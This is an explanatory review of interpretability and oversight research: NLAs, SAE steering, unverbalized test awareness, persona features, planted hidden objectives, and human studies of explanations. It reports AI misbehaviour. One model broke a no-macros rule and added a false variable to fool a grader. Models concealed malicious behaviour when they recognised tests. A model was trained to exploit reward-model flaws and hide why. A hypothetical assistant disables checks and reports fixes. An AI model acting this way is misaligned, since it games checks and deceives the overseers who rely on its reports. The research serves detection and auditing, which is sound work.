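A feature can be active without affecting what the model does. To find out whether it matters, researchers change the activation and see whether the behavior changes. They add a direction Δ with strength α:

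*h* → *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

With an SAE, Δ can be a feature's direction. With an NLA, researchers can edit the description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and take the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the rhyming couplet, using Claude Opus 4.6. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words such as "carrots", and added the resulting direction at the end of the first line. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and usually wrote "mouse" or "house" instead. But steering succeeded only about half the time overall, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

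Because "mouse" was in the edited description, the added direction might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random direction. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

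Steering shows that a direction can change a behavior, but the model may usually produce that behavior through a different mechanism. Researchers therefore also remove features and check whether the behavior stops.

NLAs can also suggest a motive. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are short commands that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone reading the script could see the broken rule and the false statement. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was also reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it, though it had written none of this. An overseer would want similar evidence when the coding assistant reports that a disabled check is fixed, because the report could be a mistake or a lie.

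### Unverbalized awareness of being tested

The best evidence that a model's internals reveal something its outputs do not comes from work on whether Opus 4.6 recognized Anthropic's tests. "Awareness" of a test here means only that the model's activations contain the information that it is being tested.

In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one transcript, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

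To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grader then decided whether each description referred to being tested, as in "this is a safety evaluation context", rather than just mentioning an exam-style question. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked the model's own words for awareness of being tested.

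The researchers applied this procedure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Verbalized awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation. Among 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

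Grader errors could inflate these rates. Each transcript has 50 descriptions that could be flagged, so if the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The 4% figure for Claude Code is meant to estimate this error, but it comes from only 50 sessions, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with 6% awareness is therefore hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

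Three manipulations give stronger support, because each should change how likely the model is to treat a situation as a test:

- **Evaluations and real use.** The researchers compared the evaluations with real traffic. One harder comparison used real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards, since these look more like alignment tests. Awareness was generally higher on the evaluations.
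- **Steering.** They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matching prompt that did not. Adding the direction raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six. This held even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in a lab. Awareness was the same or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

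Together, these results make it likely that the method tracks something real, but they don't show that its percentages are accurate. On the blackmail evaluation, NLA-measured awareness was lower than verbalized awareness, apparently because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. If awareness were visible at 10 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

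A verbalizer's mention of a test is better evidence that the model had already recognized the test than the model's answer to a direct question. The verbalizer receives only one activation and no question. A model that is asked whether the transcript came from a test might work out the answer only then, and a deceptive model might lie.

It also matters whether recognizing a test changes what the model does. In the Jacobian lens experiments, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens output during alignment evaluations. Removing the model's representations of those words could bring out malicious behavior that it had otherwise concealed. So if the coding assistant behaves well in 362 elicited transcripts but its activations show that it recognized most of them as tests, the overseer has learned little about what it does for real users.

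### OpenAI's persona features

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the same SAE on the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked features by how much their average activation had risen, then steered the model with the top-ranked features.

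The feature with the most control over the misalignment was one OpenAI named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made the answers less malicious. In some models fine-tuned on data with only a small share of bad examples, the feature was more active than before fine-tuning, even though OpenAI's tests found no misalignment.

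That last result suggests that features could help overseers detect rare behavior, since the internal signs of a fault may be more common than the fault itself. Suppose a feature for getting around checks is active in one in 500 of the coding assistant's sessions, because the assistant considers disabling a check and usually decides against it. It actually disables a check in only one session in 10,000. By the rule of three, an overseer would need about 1,500 random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the feature active, and about 30,000 for the same chance of seeing a check disabled. Nobody knows whether real faults follow this pattern. If a model never considers a harmful action until some unusual situation arises, its features would give no early sign.

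### What internal methods miss

All of these methods need activations, which a model produces only when it processes an input. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, and nobody has run it on that phrase, no SAE, attribution graph or NLA will show what happens. The sampling arithmetic for transcripts therefore applies to activations too.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, some of which had hidden triggers, with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors from the weights. The method works only if an earlier version of the model is available and the fault came from the later training.

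#### Averages and gaps

Even when the sample includes the relevant session, the way feature strengths are summarized matters. Suppose a feature for hiding a disabled check has a strength of 10 in the 100 bad sessions and zero in all the others. Its average over 1,000,000 sessions is 0.001. A feature for Python code with a strength of 1 in half the sessions averages 0.5, 500 times as high. Ranking features by average strength therefore describes typical behavior, just as a set of prototypes does. Ranking by maximum strength would put the feature for hiding a disabled check first. OpenAI could rely on averages because its fine-tuned models often gave malicious answers to the prompts it used.

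The dictionary may also have no feature for the behavior. An SAE's loss is averaged over its training data, so a feature that matters in one session out of 10,000 can reduce the average by only one ten-thousandth of its effect in that session. Because the dictionary has limited space, training will usually favor more common features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in a test model that had learned the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and exploited them. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for one of the model's habits, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the habits.

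An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have such gaps. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones, but an overseer should not take a high reconstruction score as evidence that a dictionary is complete. Likewise, an NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and that fifth could contain the information about a rare behavior.

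#### Misleading labels

Researchers often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of an early language model, showed that this can mislead them. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared a clear pattern, but sentences from a different collection of text could show a different pattern for the same neuron. Each collection covered only a narrow part of the language, so the neuron seemed to have a simple meaning that it didn't have.

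#### Invented details

NLAs avoid labels, but their descriptions sometimes include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not noticeably reduce the share of false claims.

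These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. An overseer would care most about claims such as "the model is hiding this from the user", which can't be checked that way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, objects that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced a given claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both points. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could detect signs of a failing test in an activation and guess the rest. They therefore treat its descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods, as they did when investigating why Opus 4.6 switched languages or misreported a tool's result.

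NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and its developers consider it impractical to run on more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Describing every token of the 13-million-token research run in *Transect* would produce about 6.5 billion tokens of text. An NLA-based search for concealment with a 4% false-positive rate would also wrongly flag about 40,000 of the coding assistant's 1,000,000 sessions, four times as many as the grader with a 1% false-positive rate.

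### Are the methods worth the effort?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had lost to a much simpler tool. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that the detector had not met in training. The simpler tool was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in an activation from labeled examples and computes

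score = *w* · *h* + *b*.

The SAEs did worse than the probes, which also need very little compute. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same on other tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results.

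These results matter for detecting known faults, but they are less relevant to discovering unknown ones. To train a probe for disabled checks, an overseer needs labeled examples of disabled checks, so she must already know about the fault. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Their argument is sound, but gaps in an SAE's dictionary weaken it most for rare behavior, where an overseer most needs discovery.

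In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave Anthropic's earlier work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example, because simple steering had worked best there. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin.

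Others question whether researchers need SAEs to study a model's internals. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models, and that researchers misread the evidence that single neurons respond to many unrelated things. If so, an overseer could avoid the gaps in an SAE's dictionary by studying the model's own neurons, though she would still have to label them. Shone and Dunlap's results give this view some support. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

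Anthropic's interpretability team changed course a year after Google DeepMind's. It had long aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such translation tools, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

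One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As this continues, an overseer who reads only transcripts will miss more of the reasoning behind an action.

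Monitors in production also address the problem of sampling, because they can run on every session. A probe or another method that needs little compute would suit that job better than an NLA, which could be run only on the sessions the probe flags. Someone would still have to decide what the probe should detect.

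## Do people catch more AI errors with examples or with feature attributions?

In experiments, neither examples nor feature attributions reliably made people better at catching AI errors, though examples did better than attributions in some of them. Participants saw an AI's answer to a small problem, sometimes with an explanation, and decided whether to accept it. Most of the experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used classifiers that labeled photographs, short texts or tables, not language-model agents.

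### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A person and an AI achieve complementary performance if they are more accurate together than either is alone.

A final decision on its own says little about reliance, because someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore asked participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. They used two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

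relative AI reliance = (wrong first decisions that the person corrected to match the AI) / (all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (right first decisions that the person kept) / (all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 of the coding assistant's sessions by herself and then sees a grader's verdicts with explanations. In ten sessions her first verdict is wrong and the grader's is right, and she switches to the grader's verdict in six of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. In five sessions her first verdict is right and the grader's is wrong, and she keeps hers in four, so her relative self-reliance is 0.8. The second number matters more for catching errors because it measures how often she keeps a correct verdict after seeing the grader's explanation for a wrong one.

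### Direct comparisons

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Every user saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the label, while others also saw the three training images with that label whose activations were closest to the picture's. One group judged labels for ImageNet pictures of everyday objects and animals, and another judged labels for pictures of dog breeds.

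The classifier was wrong about two thirds of the pictures. Half of its errors were on ordinary photographs and half on adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. The table gives users' average accuracy.

| What users saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
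| Confidence and extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, examples helped most. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, users could see in the examples that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. The heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. A heatmap of the main object made without using the classifier did about as well as GradCAM, so users probably learned little from the heatmaps about how the classifier worked.

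On dog images, users did significantly worse with examples than with confidence scores alone. Many lay users couldn't distinguish the breed in the picture from a very similar breed in the examples. On the adversarial dog images, users did best with no explanation, because both heatmaps and examples tended to make them agree with the AI's wrong label.

In typical use, however, examples look like the best method for dog images. Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed the results without the adversarial images, weighting the other types by how often each occurs in the dataset. In that analysis, users with examples were right 82.9% of the time, ahead of the classifier alone (81.1%) and every other group. The classifier had labeled about 71% of those images correctly and with high confidence, so anything that makes people agree with it more readily will usually raise their accuracy. An overseer who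 chose an explanation method by its average performance on ordinary cases could therefore end up with one that makes unusual errors harder to catch.

The study also included 11 experts, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The six who saw examples averaged 76.7% on ImageNet and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, though these groups are too small to establish much. A common automatic test of heatmaps, which checks whether they highlight the right object, was a poor guide to the lay users' accuracy, with correlations no higher than 0.22.

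In 2023, Chen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for examples, but they had only 26 participants. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a biography. Participants first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the AI's prediction. Eight cases came with LIME scores, and the other eight came with the two most similar training examples, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

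| Condition | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With AI and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With AI and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Only examples produced complementary performance on both tasks, and their advantage over feature scores was even larger when the AI was wrong. With examples, participants answered 34 of 78 such cases correctly across both tasks, only slightly fewer than the 38 they got right when working on the same cases alone. With feature scores, they answered 16 of 78 correctly, about half the 31 they got right alone.

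The examples seem to have helped because they showed where the AI had failed before. Participants overrode the AI's error in 20 of 23 cases when it had been wrong about both neighboring examples, but in only 9 of 33 when it had been right about both. Participants could also learn from the examples. One rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did two professors' biographies. With feature scores, unsure participants tended to defer to the AI, and some who disagreed with the highlighted words accepted its prediction anyway.

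Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most of their participants had experience with machine learning, and all had to think aloud, which may have made them study the explanations more carefully than usual.

Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people a harder task, naming bird species with the help of reference pictures. The AI was right in 7 of 12 trials. Participants saw its suggestion alone, with SHAP highlights, with the two most similar training images, or with highlighted versions of those images.

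| Condition | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups, including the one that saw no explanation, did better than both their own first answers and the AI. Examples made people more willing to accept correct advice than features did. But people who saw examples, alone or with highlights, abandoned significantly more correct answers than those who saw no explanation. Examples and features did not differ significantly on this measure.

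Good examples were part of the problem. Casolin and colleagues counted an example-based explanation as high quality if both images showed the species the AI suggested, and nearly all the explanations met this standard. When the AI was wrong, the participant saw two pictures of the wrong species that closely resembled the bird they were trying to identify. Such an explanation may accurately show what misled the AI but also mislead the person in the same way.

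In a second test, participants had to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw examples guessed the suggestion correctly 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only features. This did not make them better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have recognized the species in the examples without understanding why the AI had chosen it.

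#### Why the experiments disagree

The results most likely differ because the examples contained different information. Chen and colleagues included the true answer for each neighbor, so an example could contradict the AI. Casolin and colleagues left the labels out to keep the two kinds of explanation comparable, and Nguyen and colleagues took examples only from the class the classifier had predicted. The tasks and participants also differed, so the content of the examples can't explain the whole difference. Casolin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature-based explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while examples did not.

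An overseer who shows reviewers similar sessions should therefore include the verdict on each one. If the assistant reported success in the two most similar sessions, and reviewers later found that it had disabled a check in both, a reviewer has a strong reason to doubt its report in the current session. As with precedents, this works only if someone has already caught the disabled checks in the earlier sessions.

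### Prediction and persuasion

People who understand an AI from its explanations should be able to predict what it will do next. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested this with advice on managing diabetes. They compared examples with rules, which give the condition that led to the advice. Rules are a kind of feature-based explanation, but unlike attribution scores, they show where the AI's decision would change.

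Rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided a piece of advice. Neither rules nor examples helped them predict the system's advice in new situations or make better decisions. Both made people more likely to follow advice, even when it was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues attribute the poor results to explanations that covered only a single decision, not the system's underlying reasoning. An overseer who studies one bad session closely to learn when the assistant will disable a check again faces the same limitation.

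The effect may also depend on the reader. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalyzed data from 242 people judging loan or job applications. When the AI was right, scores for the features of one application improved decisions more than a general summary of the model did. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, these scores reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% among people who do not especially enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among people who do. The increase is weak evidence because it comes from only 133 decisions, but it suggests that a persuasive explanation may mislead even careful reviewers.

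### Perceived fairness

People may understand an example and still consider it a poor justification for a decision. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people how just they found automated decisions, such as those about loans and insurance. One explanation compared a customer to a 38-year-old driver with similar habits who had an accident the following year. Other explanations listed changes that would have altered the decision, showed how strongly each factor counted, or described how outcomes varied between groups.

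Binns and colleagues found that explanation style made little difference when participants saw only one style. Participants who compared several styles rated case-based explanations as less appropriate and the decision process as less fair, most consistently in comparison with explanations of what would have changed the decision. Their concerns included arbitrariness, generalizing about individuals, and indignity. For example, a person refused a loan might reasonably question why someone else's behavior is relevant to her.

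Jonathan Dodge and colleagues later found the same preference when an algorithm predicted which defendants would reoffend. Some participants objected that similar cases did little to explain how the algorithm reached its conclusion. One thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended. In 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the algorithm predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

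In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (2022), Dodge concludes that designers should avoid case-based explanations unless the model itself decides by comparing neighboring cases. He argues that these explanations misrepresent how other models reach their decisions. He also cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, which found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

His objection is convincing where an explanation must justify a decision to the person it affects. But an overseer is trying to catch errors, and a set of neighbors that contradicts the AI is a useful warning even though it justifies the decision badly. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who overrode an error most often did so because of such a contradiction.

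### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

In all of these experiments, participants knew what an error would look like, such as the wrong bird or the wrong profession. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder problem of whether explanations can reveal that a model depends on an irrelevant signal when the user doesn't know which signal to look for.

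The researchers built faulty image classifiers that relied on an irrelevant signal in the images. For example, they added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a prepubescent child's hand, so a classifier could learn to recognize the tag instead of the bones. Other classifiers learned to depend on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

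They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produced heatmaps. Concept activation used a method called TCAV to measure how much a prediction depended on a user-defined concept, such as "tag". Training-point ranking used influence functions to list the most influential training images.

When the researchers knew the signal and tested for it, heatmaps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes, though both did poorly on the blur. If the tester started from an image containing the signal, the ranking also placed more such images near the top. But heatmaps often highlighted a tag even when the classifier did not depend on it.

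When the researchers looked only at explanations of images without the signal, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault. An overseer is in the same position if they have explanations for thousands of the coding assistant's ordinary sessions but none for a session with a disabled check.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them were warned about possible irrelevant signals. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

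| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV needs the user to name the concept, so they had to suspect the fault already. Without a warning, people shown heatmaps or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, so they may have had some doubts. People shown influential examples gave the same middling rating every time.

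#### The reply

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the explanations contained more information than this experiment suggests. They object that Adebayo and colleagues used different units for each kind of explanation, which makes the scores hard to interpret or compare. When they tested these measures themselves, heatmaps of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal ones.

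Their alternative replaces the human user with a trained classifier. For each irrelevant signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognize simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell faulty models from normal ones, using explanations from 70 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. A score of 50% would mean the classifier had found no usable information.

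| Explanation | Score on simple 2D shapes | Score on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Heatmaps of the 3D shapes revealed the fault at least 98% of the time, even when the picture contained neither the signal nor the shape associated with it. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

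This is good evidence that ordinary cases can contain traces of a hidden fault. It is weaker evidence that anyone could discover an unknown fault this way, because the classifier, like a probe, needed labeled examples, here many models with exactly the same fault. The result also does not contradict the original finding about people, since it shows that the information was there but people could not see it.

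### Information that people fail to use

Guo and colleagues separate the value of a signal to an ideal decision-maker from what a real person gains. Let Z be an explanation and A the decision people make without it. Three quantities then matter:

- R(Z) − R(∅) is what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation alone.
- R(A, Z) − R(A) is what the explanation could add to the decisions people already make.
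- B(with Z) − B(without Z) is how much people's actual performance changes.

An explanation can do well on the first quantity but badly on the second if it tells people what they already know. It can also do well on the second but badly on the third if people overlook or misread it.

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Feature highlights raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points and examples by about 8. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the three margins of error overlap. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing any explanation at all, which could have made people more willing to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were.

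In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained useful information but added almost nothing to what readers could work out for themselves, and accuracy changed by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without explanations. Their paper also cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

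A third demonstration, by Guo and colleagues, is closer to an alignment audit. They trained one small language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A judge then had to identify which model was which, given an input and its most important SAE features. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge would need, but the actual judge, the language model Qwen3-14B standing in for a person, improved by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. A human auditor might do better or worse and, unlike this judge, would usually not know which fault to look for.

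### From classifiers to agents

These experiments are a limited guide to rare misbehavior by agents, mainly because their AIs were wrong so often. The error rate was 37.5% in Chen and colleagues' study, 42% in Casolin and colleagues', and about two thirds in Nguyen and colleagues'. Participants who expect frequent mistakes have reason to stay alert, but a reviewer who has read thousands of harmless sessions may become less attentive. None of these studies measured how examples or features would affect such a reviewer.

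The experiments also gave participants every case they needed to judge. Suppose a reviewer opens all 100 of the coding assistant's bad sessions, notices the disabled check in 60, and then sees a grader's mistaken verdict that each session is acceptable. If she kept her objections at the rates in Casolin and colleagues' study, she would still object to about 53 sessions with no explanation, 50 with features and 48 with examples. These differences are small compared with the difficulty of finding the sessions in the first place.

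Explanations could be more useful for reviewing agent transcripts than for reviewing photographs. Most people can take in a picture of a bird at a glance, which is impossible with a transcript of several million tokens. Guo and colleagues' framework implies that explanations can help more when people extract less from the raw material, so a feature score that directs a reviewer to the line where the assistant disabled a check could save her hours. This is a reason to run new experiments with long transcripts, since their results can't be predicted from the older ones.

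The persuasive effect of explanations probably carries over from bird classifiers to the coding assistant, and could be worse because the assistant, unlike a classifier, also tells the user that the problem is fixed. A reviewer who reads that message and then sees two similar sessions with genuine fixes has even less reason to look at the test file.

Adebayo and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on discovery, although it used image classifiers and older methods. Participants failed to reject faulty models even though the fault appeared more than 85% of the time when its trigger was present. Many agent failures occur far less reliably. Heatmaps or influential examples for ordinary sessions are therefore unlikely to lead a reviewer to the disabled checks unless she already suspects them.

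## Which methods found the faults planted in test models?

Adebayo and colleagues built the faulty classifiers themselves, so they could tell when participants missed a fault. Someone auditing a real language model doesn't know in advance what faults it has. If she finds a worrying SAE feature but nothing in a search of the transcripts, she can't tell whether the search missed a fault or the feature was harmless. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behavior in a model, giving auditors different tools, and counting how often each tool leads them to that behavior.

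### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a motive as well as a set of habits. They invented 52 flaws in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training. These imaginary reward models liked recipes with chocolate in them, for example, and disliked answers that told people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do three things:

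1. It learned about the flaws from documents that another model had written, such as news stories and paper abstracts. Some of these cited a made-up Oxford study.
2. It learned to exploit 47 of the flaws, first by imitating examples and then through reinforcement learning.
3. It learned to hide its reason for doing so, partly by practicing against prompts designed to extract a confession.

After this training, the model also exploited the five flaws it had never practiced, and sometimes new flaws described in a news article in the prompt. It had therefore learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, rather than just 47 separate habits.

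Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was made. One of its odd behaviors was ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to explain this behavior as an attempt to exploit known flaws in reward models and list more than 90% of those flaws.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
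| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Chat, prefilling, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Prefilling, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Chat with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three winning teams identified the planted fault by finding the made-up documents. They had a sample of 4.5 million pretraining texts, of which about 450 (0.01%) were made up. A team reading at random would have needed about 30,000 texts for a 95% chance of seeing a made-up one.

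Team 1 won through the work of a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active at the final period. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose most strongly activating texts were about flaws in reward models.

Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject abruptly, for example to recommend a movie, and then examined similar features. One of these led to 44 training examples, out of about 70,000, from which the researchers had forgotten to remove a tag marking the model's hidden reasoning. The team used the tag in prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply) and confirmed more odd habits. When it finally gave the model a list of all the habits,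 the eighth most active feature was about flaws in reward models.

Team 3 started hundreds of replies with a line like "I should remember not to mention" and let the model finish them. Some of the completions mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. Searching the training data for those words would have found the documents that revealed the fault, but the team found them slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name, a shortcut that would probably not exist in a real audit.

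Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself an average of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors and never found their cause. Marks and colleagues are confident that the team could have succeeded, because the model describes the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name. They think that without the training data, the team had too many explanations to choose from. For instance, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly to show each behavior.

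#### Did the SAE find the objective or search the data?

Team 1's quick win may not show that an SAE can reveal a model's secrets, because the SAE may only have matched one text about badly behaved AI with another. Marks and colleagues later entered the sentence Team 1 had used into a semantic search, which uses a small separate model to find the training texts closest to it in meaning. The search returned one of the made-up documents as its 20th result, without using the model under audit.

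In other tests, the SAE revealed evidence of the fault that a search of the training data missed. An auditor who searches the data for a recipe that oddly includes chocolate usually finds nothing incriminating, because the documents that explain the chocolate are not recipes. But when the model wrote such recipes, its active features included some for flaws in reward models. The researchers also examined the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active on that token more than 90% of the time, and two of them were about flaws in reward models. An overseer could review all 83 in an afternoon, even without a specific fault in mind.

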